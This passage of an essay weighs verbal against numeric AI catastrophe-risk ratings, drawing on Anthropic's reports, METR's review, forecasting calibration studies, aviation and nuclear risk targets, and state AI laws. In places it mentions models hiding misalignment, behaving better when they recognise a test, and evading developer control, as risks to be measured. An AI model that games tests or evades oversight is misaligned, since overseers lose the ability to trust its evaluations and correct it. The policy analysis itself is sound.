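Many people would call any of the risks in the first column "very low", but far fewer would say the same about a 26% chance of catastrophe within ten years. To keep the ten-year risk below 1%, the risk in each four-month period would have to stay below about 0.034%, or 1 in 3,000.

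The assumption of independence makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Anthropic's general approach to training has a flaw that causes a catastrophe, and no risk otherwise. Each new report might reasonably put the risk at 1% until the flaw appears or evidence rules it out, but the total over ten years would still be 1%, because all the reports would describe the same uncertainty. Anthropic's models probably share some risks, since the company trains successive models in similar ways. But new models are more capable, so the risk per period may rise. The 26% figure is therefore a poor forecast, though it illustrates how much the time period matters.

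Expected harm simply adds up across periods, whether or not they are independent. If it is 2 units in each period, it is 60 units over 30 periods. This assumes that each period's figure already allows for the chance that an earlier catastrophe has changed the situation. A rating of "low" for one period could therefore be consistent with a large expected harm over a decade.

The February survey has a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Staff answered a question about three months, but the next full risk report came six months later. If the model had had a 49% chance of reaching the threshold in each three-month period, independently, its chance of reaching it before that report would have been 1 − 0.51², or about 74%.

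### What the argument shows without numbers

Anthropic's verbal breakdown is still useful because its formula helps readers find the weak points in the argument. thezvi calls the formula an "accounting identity", true by definition, and doubts that it helps much when nobody can measure the terms. thezvi accepts, with reservations, that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, disputes that people would mitigate it, and finds the arguments about context-dependent misalignment weak because they rely mostly on Anthropic's experience. Readers can follow and test these objections without agreeing on any probability.

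In the branch for pervasive misalignment, "somewhat likely to be mitigated" reduces the harm by a factor of only two or three, while "very unlikely" reduces it by a factor of 10 to 100 in the first illustration and 5 to 20 on the American scale. On both scales, most of the reduction comes from the claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, so better evidence for that claim would be especially valuable.

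METR's review of the staff survey was similarly useful because it identified a weak step, from "the model can't automate research" to "the risk is low", and suggested what evidence would strengthen it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also assessed the supporting claims separately from the conclusion. METR would have had much less to check if Anthropic had given only a single percentage.

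Words may also reflect a team's views more accurately when its members can agree on a ranking but not on numbers. Anthropic's staff could agree that they were less confident about context-dependent misalignment than about pervasive misalignment, even if their individual estimates differed by a factor of ten. A single agreed figure might hide that disagreement.

Readers can't tell from the words whether the total risk is below a given limit, or how far apart two people's estimates are. thezvi was inclined to rate the overall risk "medium" instead of "low", but also called catastrophic harm in the near term "clearly still unlikely" and noted that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic's "low" and thezvi's "medium" could reflect the same probability of catastrophe, or probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

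## Fields that have tied words to numbers, and their record

Some intelligence offices, drug regulators and aircraft certifiers have for years defined words as ranges of probabilities, as an AI developer could do with "low". Their records differ, largely because the events they assess happen at different rates. Forecasters of foreign affairs usually learn within a year whether they were right, and drug companies can count side effects in thousands of patients. Aircraft engineers set limits for failures so rare that most engineers will never see one.

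### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Between 2005 and 2011, analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government put numbers next to most of their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. In one report, they judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The finished reports that went to outside readers left out the numbers.

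Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 of these forecasts with what happened. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The analysts averaged 0.074, and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

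The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated, with a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between the stated probability and how often the events happened. Most of the gap came from underconfidence, with analysts giving numbers too close to 50%. They were more underconfident about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers.

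A simple correction removed much of the error. It replaced each forecast *f* with

*f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), where *a* = 2.2,

which pushes probabilities away from 50%. A forecast of 75% becomes about 92%, and one of 10% becomes about 0.8%. This reduced the typical gap to 4.2 points, though on the same forecasts that the researchers had used to choose the value of *a*. They warn other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts first.

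This is impressive evidence that analysts can attach meaningful numbers to political judgments, but it reveals little about very small risks. The analysts could choose only nine values, and the lowest above zero was 10%, so their record can't show whether they could have distinguished a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

Even for ordinary political events, many judgments were hard to score. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the office considered too imprecise to translate. Among those with numbers, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. A developer that attached a percentage to "significantly harmful outcomes" could have the same problem.

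The numbers may not have made the analysts more accurate, but readers seem to have needed them. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the follow-up study, took 2,013 forecasts from such reports that used only probability words, translated them into numbers, and again found very good calibration and some underconfidence. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed the whole Canadian programme and found that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the words.

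Other security officials have done much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly on current facts such as whether NATO outspends the rest of the world on defence. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, and those they put at 10% were true 32% of the time. The officials were similarly overconfident in a random subset of answers that used probability words instead of percentages. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

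The difference from the Canadian results is probably due largely to how people made the judgments. The officials answered quickly and alone, while the Canadian analysts wrote about their own specialities, and managers and often colleagues reviewed their work. An AI developer's final risk rating is more like the Canadian forecasts, but the survey of 16 Anthropic staff about replacing an entry-level researcher was closer to the officials' survey.

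An agency's accuracy is harder to check when it publishes its forecasts only in words. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) had analysts read verbal forecasts and supply the missing probabilities. Mandel (2019) doubts the study's conclusions, mainly because of how it estimated those probabilities. If the people supplying the numbers misunderstand the words, the original forecasters can get a bad score for probabilities they did not intend.

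### How much accuracy rounding loses

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018) describes this case and measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when broad categories replace percentages.

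The researchers used 888,328 percentage forecasts from a tournament in which 1,832 people answered 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. With seven equal bands, for example, a forecast of 3% becomes about 7%.

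The table shows how much worse the scores became on average. The "superforecasters" were the top 2% of participants in each year.

| Bands | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, using the current American intelligence scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three, like low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two, like "we judge" or its opposite | 31% | 562% |

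The loss on the current American scale is small for most people. Superforecasters lose more because their original scores were so good and a few questions greatly raise their average loss. With seven equal bands, their median loss was 10% and their average loss was 40%.

Precision near zero is useful only if the forecaster has the skill to justify it. Friedman and colleagues tested this range by rounding forecasts between 0% and 14%, the lowest of seven equal bands, to 7%. Rounding made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, the average score worsened by 3.4%, but the median improved by 0.5%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved both the average and the median for the whole group. Many people's lowest numbers were apparently too low, so replacing them with 7% did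 little harm and sometimes helped.

The Brier score is also a poor test of tiny probabilities. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

A developer could have an excellent Brier score and still be badly wrong about its smallest risks. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% and the developer says 1%, the forecast is 100 times too high, but the error adds only about 0.0001 to the expected score. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, about 100 times as much.

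The tournament probably understates how much accuracy verbal forecasts lose in practice. Participants gave numbers rather than words, and replacing each number with the midpoint of its band assumes that readers know exactly which band the author meant. A misreading like Kennedy's would add to any loss from rounding. However, participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results may not apply to risks over several years.

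### Side effects in drug leaflets

European drug regulation ties words to much smaller numbers than the intelligence scales do. A 2009 European Commission guideline gives each frequency term for side effects a range ten times lower than the one before it. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) compares such definitions with what members of the public think the words mean.

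| Term | Official frequency | Average public estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Very common" | 10% or more | 60% |
| "Common" | 1% to 10% | 59% |
| "Uncommon" | 0.1% to 1% | 18% |
| "Rare" | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% |
| "Very rare" | below 0.01% | no pooled average |

Companies can check the official frequencies because many people take the same medicine. They normally base them on the share of patients who had the side effect in clinical trials or safety studies. If sources suggest different bands, companies usually have to choose the higher one. The guideline also rules out vague reassurance such as "well tolerated".

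A company must still give a frequency for a side effect that no patient had in the trials. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, so the limit is low only when *n* is large. With 3,600 patients it is 1 in 1,200, which falls in the guideline's "rare" band. To call the side effect "very rare", the company would need more than 30,000 patients without a case.

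The public's average estimate for "rare" was 10%, at least 100 times the official frequency, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 80%. But some of this gap may come from asking for percentages. Andreadis and colleagues mention a study of 262 breast cancer patients who had to choose from options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000, the bottom of the official band. The patients couldn't choose anything above 1 in 100, so this result could be too low, just as the 10% average could be too high.

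Another study, *Risk communication in clinical trials*, gave patients a frequency and asked them to choose the word. For 1 in 4,000, officially "rare", 34% chose "uncommon" and only 24% chose "rare". For 1 in 200, officially "uncommon", 45% chose "common". The most popular answer was one band too high in both cases. Patients seem to use the words differently from regulators, but the difference may be closer to tenfold than a hundredfold when patients start from a frequency.

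People's estimates of side-effect risk are much closer to the official frequencies when they are given numbers instead of words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. The average estimate for a "common" side effect was 34% with the word and 8% with the equivalent number. For a "rare" one, it was 18% with the word and 2.1% with the number. The 2.1% estimate is still more than 20 times the top of the official band for "rare".

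Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, found the same pattern in ten randomised trials. People who saw numbers gave lower and more accurate estimates, were more satisfied with the information, and said they would be more likely to take the medicine. But in the studies that reported it, only 9% to 50% of people who saw a number gave the correct probability afterwards. Printing the official word next to the number may undo some of the benefit, as in the cancer-treatment experiment by Knapp and colleagues.

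It is less clear whether better estimates make patients safer. Yang and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on regulated medicine information, and none directly showed a reduction in medication errors, side effects or deaths. The leaflet scheme ties its words to reliable numbers, but after decades of official use, the public still does not interpret the words as those numbers.

### One in a billion flight hours

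Aircraft certification uses probability words for events too rare to count. American and European guidance for large aeroplanes requires any catastrophic system failure, generally one that would kill many people, to be "extremely improbable". This means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

The figure came from accident statistics and a rough assumption. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aeroplane might have 100 different catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally:

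(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Nobody can confirm this figure just by flying the aircraft. By the rule used for side effects, setting an upper limit of one in a billion per flight hour would take three billion flight hours without the failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works backwards to every combination of failures that could cause it. If either of two failures would be enough, they add the probabilities (when these are small). If both have to happen, they multiply them, provided the failures are independent. Suppose two control computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. The probability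 is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which meets the target. Failures that happen once in 100,000 hours are common enough for manufacturers to measure in tests and in service, so they can check the inputs even though they can't check the answer.

The calculation depends heavily on the two computers failing independently. If one computer failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other computer, such as a fire or a shared power supply, the probability of losing both is about 1 in 10 million per hour. That is 100 times the permitted level, even though each computer is as reliable as before. For this reason engineers also look for shared causes, and the rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable.

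The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the method can fail when an assumption is wrong, however precise the failure rates are. Its MCAS software could push the nose down automatically, based on a reading from one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation, and it classified the hazard in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". The guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, the crews faced several confusing warnings at once, and 346 people died.

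Nuclear regulators use a similar approach. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. In practice, engineers commonly aim for at most one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total, so that rate would have produced about two cases. Five reactors have suffered such damage in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The comparison is rough because the reactors varied greatly in design and many were not built to the American target. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors, so treating their failures as independent would have been a serious mistake.

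### What is missing for AI catastrophes

AI developers could keep a record like the Canadian one for some of their judgments. Anthropic's forecast of how often effective jailbreaks would be publicly available was specific enough to check, and so was the question of whether a model would replace an entry-level researcher within three months. If companies scored hundreds of such forecasts, readers would learn how well calibrated company staff were on such questions, but little about whether they could tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

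A period without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the probability of one is small. Suppose ten similar developers had each used powerful models for three years without causing a catastrophe. If we treat these as 30 independent developer-years, the rule for side effects gives an upper limit of 3/30, or 10% a year. METR was right to count months of public use without major incidents as some reassurance, but such a short record cannot by itself establish a figure such as 0.1%. It is also weaker evidence about the next model, which will have different abilities.

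The alternative is to calculate the risk from its parts. Anthropic's August 2026 formula is structured somewhat like a fault tree, but Anthropic has no measured rate for severe hidden misalignment. Many of its other claims also depend partly on its claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities, so they would all lose support if that claim were wrong.

Testing the parts is also harder in AI. An AI model might behave better because it recognises a test, which an aircraft sensor doesn't do. AI developers replace their models within months, so they have less time to learn from failures than manufacturers, who can use the same sensor for decades.

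Aviation made "one in a billion" a routine engineering target, but the target applies mostly to hardware failures. Aviation authorities don't generally ask for the probability that an aircraft's software, the part most like an AI model, contains a dangerous error. Instead, they require stricter design, review and testing when an error could have worse consequences.

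## Should AI developers be required to state numeric thresholds?

Aviation authorities regulate hardware with a numeric limit and software with rules about how developers work. Lawmakers could take either approach to AI. A requirement to state "numeric thresholds" could mean at least five duties, and someone could reasonably support one while opposing another.

| Duty | What a developer might have to write | What remains open |
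|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | "A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths from one incident" | How likely it is |
| Test-score threshold | "We add safeguards if the model solves half of our hacking tasks" | How much harm a given score leads to |
| Probability threshold | "We will not release a model with more than a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe" | How the developer estimates that chance |
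| Fixed scale | "'Very low' always means 0.01–0.1% a year" | Whether "very low" is acceptable |
| Published range with reasons | "We put the yearly chance at 0.01–0.5%, mainly because ..." | Whether that range is acceptable |

A probability threshold is a limit on risk, a published range is an estimate of it, and each is much less useful without the other. If a developer promises to keep the risk below 0.1% a year but then rates its model only as "low", readers know the limit but have to trust that the developer compared the model with it. If the developer instead publishes an estimate of 0.01–0.5% and no limit, readers know how large it thinks the risk is but not how much risk would make it stop.

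Test-score thresholds often contain percentages that look like probabilities of harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. Its sample limit for hacking is reached when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The 50% is a success rate on test problems, not a probability of harm. METR warns that the safeguards it lists for each tier may not be sufficient, so it is giving an example of a precise limit without claiming that this one is safe.

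### What current rules ask for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could base the thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and most chose capabilities. Three American states have since turned parts of this promise into law.

California came first with SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is precise about severity, defining a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime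 without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition gives no number for how likely a "material" risk has to be. A cutoff based only on probability, which could count a 1 in 1,000 chance as material but not a 1 in a million chance, would ignore the size of the harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people is an expected 0.05 deaths, while a 1 in a million chance of killing 50 million people is an expected 50 deaths, 1,000 times as many.

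Other bills have used different words for likelihood. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, New York's proposed RAISE Act covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk". On Kent's scale, "probable" means about 63–87%, so a law about probable harm could exclude nearly every danger that developers discuss in their risk reports. Courts interpret such phrases through precedent, not intelligence scales or surveys, but they would still have to decide how likely a harm must be for the law to cover it.

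New York's final law uses California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul had criticised the original bill for imposing obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 are more specific about many things, but not about likelihood. The definition in Illinois's SB 315 is also "virtually identical", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

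All three laws require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose these thresholds themselves and don't have to make them numeric. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but a result of "low" would apparently be enough.

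The event defined in the law also differs from the one in developers' reports. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. An incident that killed 60 people could meet California's severity threshold, but presumably not Anthropic's. Such an incident is also much more likely than an existential catastrophe. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the "very low" in the company's February report as its view of the risk that California regulates.

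According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, which begin in 2028. An intermediate version of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents so that they can judge whether a developer has complied. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a rating of "low" is correct, but if the developer had published a numerical range, they could compare it with its staff's internal estimates. The same version requires machine-readable risk summaries. These would make it easier to feed every developer's ratings into a language model, but the model's conversion of "low" into a probability would still be a guess.

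New York might be able to require developers to define their probability words without passing another law. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) creates an AI office within the state's financial regulator and allows it to consider extra publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency.

The European Union comes closer to asking for a probability. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have to assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says this step "quantifies" both. That is too strong, because the Code's measure on risk estimation also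 allows qualitative estimates and gives "unlikely" as an example.

Companies that sign the Code must describe and justify their criteria for an acceptable risk, but they choose the criteria. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. A company could therefore comply by publishing a detailed distribution for when a more dangerous model will arrive, while using a single word to describe how likely that model is to cause harm.

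### Deriving a test limit from a risk limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a way to use probabilities without making every decision depend on them. They distinguish capability thresholds, which describe model capabilities that require further action, from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

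Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

For example, a company could decide that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage. Its experts could then estimate how much a model would add to that chance at different scores on a hacking test.

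| Test score | Estimated addition to the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02 points |
| 50% | 0.08 points |
| 70% | 0.3 points |

The company sets its test limit at 50%. When a new model scores 45%, staff can decide from the test result without estimating the risk again. If later incidents suggest that the experts' figures were three times too low, a score of 50% now adds 0.24 points, and the company has to lower the limit to about 30%.

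This approach would make test limits easier to criticise. The designer of Anthropic's research tasks set the limit of 0.6 by judgment, so outsiders can disagree with it but have no calculation to check. In the invented example, they could dispute the tolerated risk, the experts' estimates or the choice of test, and each dispute would need different evidence.

The approach is still limited by the accuracy of the estimates that link scores to harm. Koessler and colleagues made their recommendation partly because such estimates were unreliable in 2024, and they thought risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role if the estimates improved.

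### What stated probabilities make possible

The simplest argument for probability thresholds is that people could compare them. If one developer accepts a 0.01% yearly chance of causing more than 50 deaths and another accepts 1%, a regulator can see that the second tolerates 100 times as much risk. The regulator couldn't see that difference if both only promised to keep risks "low". The comparison works only if the rule specifies the event, the period and the safeguards that developers assume.

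Setting a numeric limit also makes people decide how much risk they are willing to accept, which they can avoid when the limit is verbal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) makes a similar argument about defining an unacceptable level of risk. A board whose members all favour "low" risk might discover that one member means 1 in 100,000 and another means 1 in 50. It is better for them to find this out before a release than after an accident. Kent's colleagues discovered the same kind of disagreement about "serious possibility" when he asked them for numbers.

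Numbers make it easier to hold a developer to account afterwards. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a serious incident at 0.1%, while an outside critic puts it at 5%. If an incident happens, it favours the critic's estimate by a factor of

5% / 0.1% = 50.

This doesn't prove the company wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. A year without an incident favours the company by a factor of only 99.9/95, or about 1.05, so it would take many such years to settle the argument in its favour.

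For harms well short of catastrophe, regulators could compare a series of numeric estimates with what happened. If a developer gives ten independent events a 1% chance each and three of them happen, its estimates were almost certainly too low, because the chance of three or more happening would be about 1 in 9,000 if the estimates were right. If the developer had only rated each probability "low", it could reply that low-probability events do happen.

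Another argument for requiring numbers is that their meaning is harder to change than that of words. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that in the policy's new version "precise language becomes vague language, throughout". The policy often calls for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and thezvi points out that Anthropic would presumably judge the strength of its own arguments. A company that changed a numeric limit from 0.1% to 1% would have to do so openly. All three state laws require large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and the EU's Code requires a log of changes.

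However, a company could keep the number and change the event it refers to. Anthropic rated the risk of "catastrophic outcomes" in February 2026 and of "significantly harmful outcomes" in April. A similar change to the event covered by a 0.1% limit would change what the company was promising. A company could also switch to a method that gives lower estimates. A useful rule would therefore also require developers to report changes to the event or the method, ideally with estimates on both the old and new bases.

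Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has made one of the most prominent demands for a numerical risk estimate. The Guardian reported in May 2025 that he wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build it. The precedent is a calculation by Arthur Compton, who reportedly approved the first nuclear test after estimating the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark's own estimate for highly advanced AI was 90%.

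This calculation would be harder for an AI company than it was for Compton, because physicists in 1945 could measure many of the quantities involved, and nobody has comparable measurements for a system that doesn't exist yet. A company's answer would therefore depend mostly on its assumptions. Publishing the calculation would at least reveal those assumptions and show whether the company's starting point was closer to Tegmark's or to Compton's.

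### Quantitative models of AI risk

The history of nuclear safety suggests that even poor early estimates can be useful. Regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers, so regulators had to show that such accidents were unlikely enough. When the first systematic study began, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

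The Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probabilities of nuclear reactor accidents, drew intense criticism when it came out in 1975, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with similarly minor events. Working out the probabilities had helped identify a real weakness, even though the estimates were disputed.

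Barrett and colleagues attempted something similar for AI in 2025 with nine models of cyberattacks. Each one covers a particular kind of attacker, target and method. It estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from each success, and it breaks these down further. Suppose that 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The yearly damage is

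20 × 50 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $2 million.

If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $6 million. With these invented figures, the breakdown shows that doubling the attempts accounts for more of the increase than the higher success rate does, so limiting the number of attacks might help more than making each attack harder.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked nine cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with a model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The experts answered, discussed their disagreements and answered again. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one of the nine scenarios. The team also tried language models as a cheaper substitute. The models gave probabilities reasonably close to the experts', but more conservative estimates of quantities such as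 the number of attackers and the damage.

One critic of this approach argues that it would be better to show cybersecurity experts everything known about an AI model and ask them directly for the yearly risk. Experts can allow for things the calculation leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, for example, many more criminals may join in and victims may spend more on defence, but the calculation treats its inputs as independent and assumes that defences stay the same. The critic also thinks that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the total, because experts who agree on every input but not on the answer must disagree about the calculation itself.

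The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, which a single percentage doesn't. Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody has yet compared the two methods on this problem. For a legal limit, the critic's objection seems more important, because the limit applies to the total. A developer could use both methods and publish the difference. If the model gave $6 million and the experts' direct estimate was $60 million, the gap would be a good reason to check whether the model left something out.

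None of these models covers loss of control over AI, the danger that Tegmark wants companies to quantify. The team considers that problem very different and is taking a more qualitative approach to it. Even for cybercrime, which has past attacks, known methods and measurable losses, the team had not yet checked its estimates against real incidents. If a law required a probability for every catastrophic risk, the most urgently needed numbers would be the ones developers have the least evidence for.

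### Objections to a numeric limit

A common objection is that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence supports. "0.03%" looks like a measurement, although it may be a guess. One reply is to publish a range, which shows the uncertainty that "very low" conceals. A range works well as an estimate but is hard to check against a limit, because it can include values on both sides of the limit.

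Suppose the limit is 0.1% a year. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The median is 0.01%, comfortably below the limit, but the average is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.51%,

which is five times too high. A law that said only "below 0.1%" would let the developer choose whichever figure it preferred. If the law is about expected harm, the average is the natural choice.

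Another objection is that numbers would expose developers to legal action and so make them more cautious or vague. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A lawyer could easily advise a company to write "low" instead of a number, because a vague word is harder to prove false. Anthropic's policy describes many of its plans as public goals instead of commitments, and thezvi, who suspects a similar motive, asks whether the purpose is to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

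The laws partly address this objection by exempting statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Publishing the reasons for an estimate would help the developer show that the estimate was reasonable. But the exemption covers only statements. Under New York's law, a large developer could also face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, and the text has no matching exemption. A company would therefore take a greater legal risk by writing "we will stay below 0.1%" in its framework than by writing "we estimate 0.01–0.5%" in a report.

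The fines are probably too small to matter much. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Companies may worry more about investors, customers and lawsuits under other laws. Lawmakers who want candid numbers could extend the good-faith exemption to estimates that a framework requires, if the company followed its published method.

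Critics also worry that a limit would pressure staff to produce estimates that fall below it. If a company may release a model only when the risk is below 0.1%, staff who estimate 0.15% have a strong incentive to look for mistakes that made the estimate too high, and much less incentive to look for mistakes that made it too low. Anthropic's survey of its technical staff had this weakness even without a probability limit, because the company followed up only with those who gave high answers.

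Verbal risk judgments are vulnerable to the same pressure. As thezvi writes of safety arguments that only have to convince the company itself, "you can always do that if it's sufficiently important to you". A numeric limit gives companies a more exact target, but it also makes the effects of the pressure easier to detect. If the published estimates of ten developers all fell between 0.08% and 0.1%, regulators would have good reason to be suspicious. Companies could reduce the problem by recording each person's estimate before any discussion and by paying outsiders to make their own estimates, as long as the pay doesn't depend on the answer. Illinois's law applies the same payment rule to auditors.

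### How many clean tests a limit needs

The most serious objection is that nobody can verify very small probabilities. The rule of three, which is used in drug trials to estimate the maximum rate of a side effect that no patient had, also applies here. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small.) To support a limit of 0.01%, testers need about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

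An AI company can easily run 30,000 tests, but making them independent and representative is much harder. If the testers reword each of 30 scenarios 1,000 times, they may learn little more than they would from 30 trials, which support an upper limit of only 10% on the failure rate. A model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested could also pass all 30,000 tests and still fail in real use.

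The result is also a failure rate per trial, while a probability threshold would normally apply to a year. If people use the model a million times a year in situations like the tests, a failure rate of 0.01% means about 100 failures. To keep the chance of even one failure in a year below 0.01%, the rate per use has to be below 1 in 10 billion, and testers would need 30 billion trials without a failure to show that. Not every failure leads to a catastrophe, so the developer could meet the limit with fewer trials if it could show that later safeguards stop nearly all failures from causing one. It would then have to estimate how often those safeguards fail.

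Supporters of numbers can correctly reply that "very low" is just as hard to verify. A number at least lets readers see how much evidence is missing. If a developer claims 0.01% on the basis of 300 clean trials, readers can work out that the trials alone support only 1%, and that the rest of the claim depends on other arguments. However, this reply is a better defence of published estimates than of legal limits. A regulator can ask a developer to explain an estimate that nobody can verify, but using it to punish the developer or reassure the public is much harder to justify.

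### A limit on text prediction

Lawmakers and companies can avoid unverifiable probabilities by setting a limit on something they can measure, such as perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

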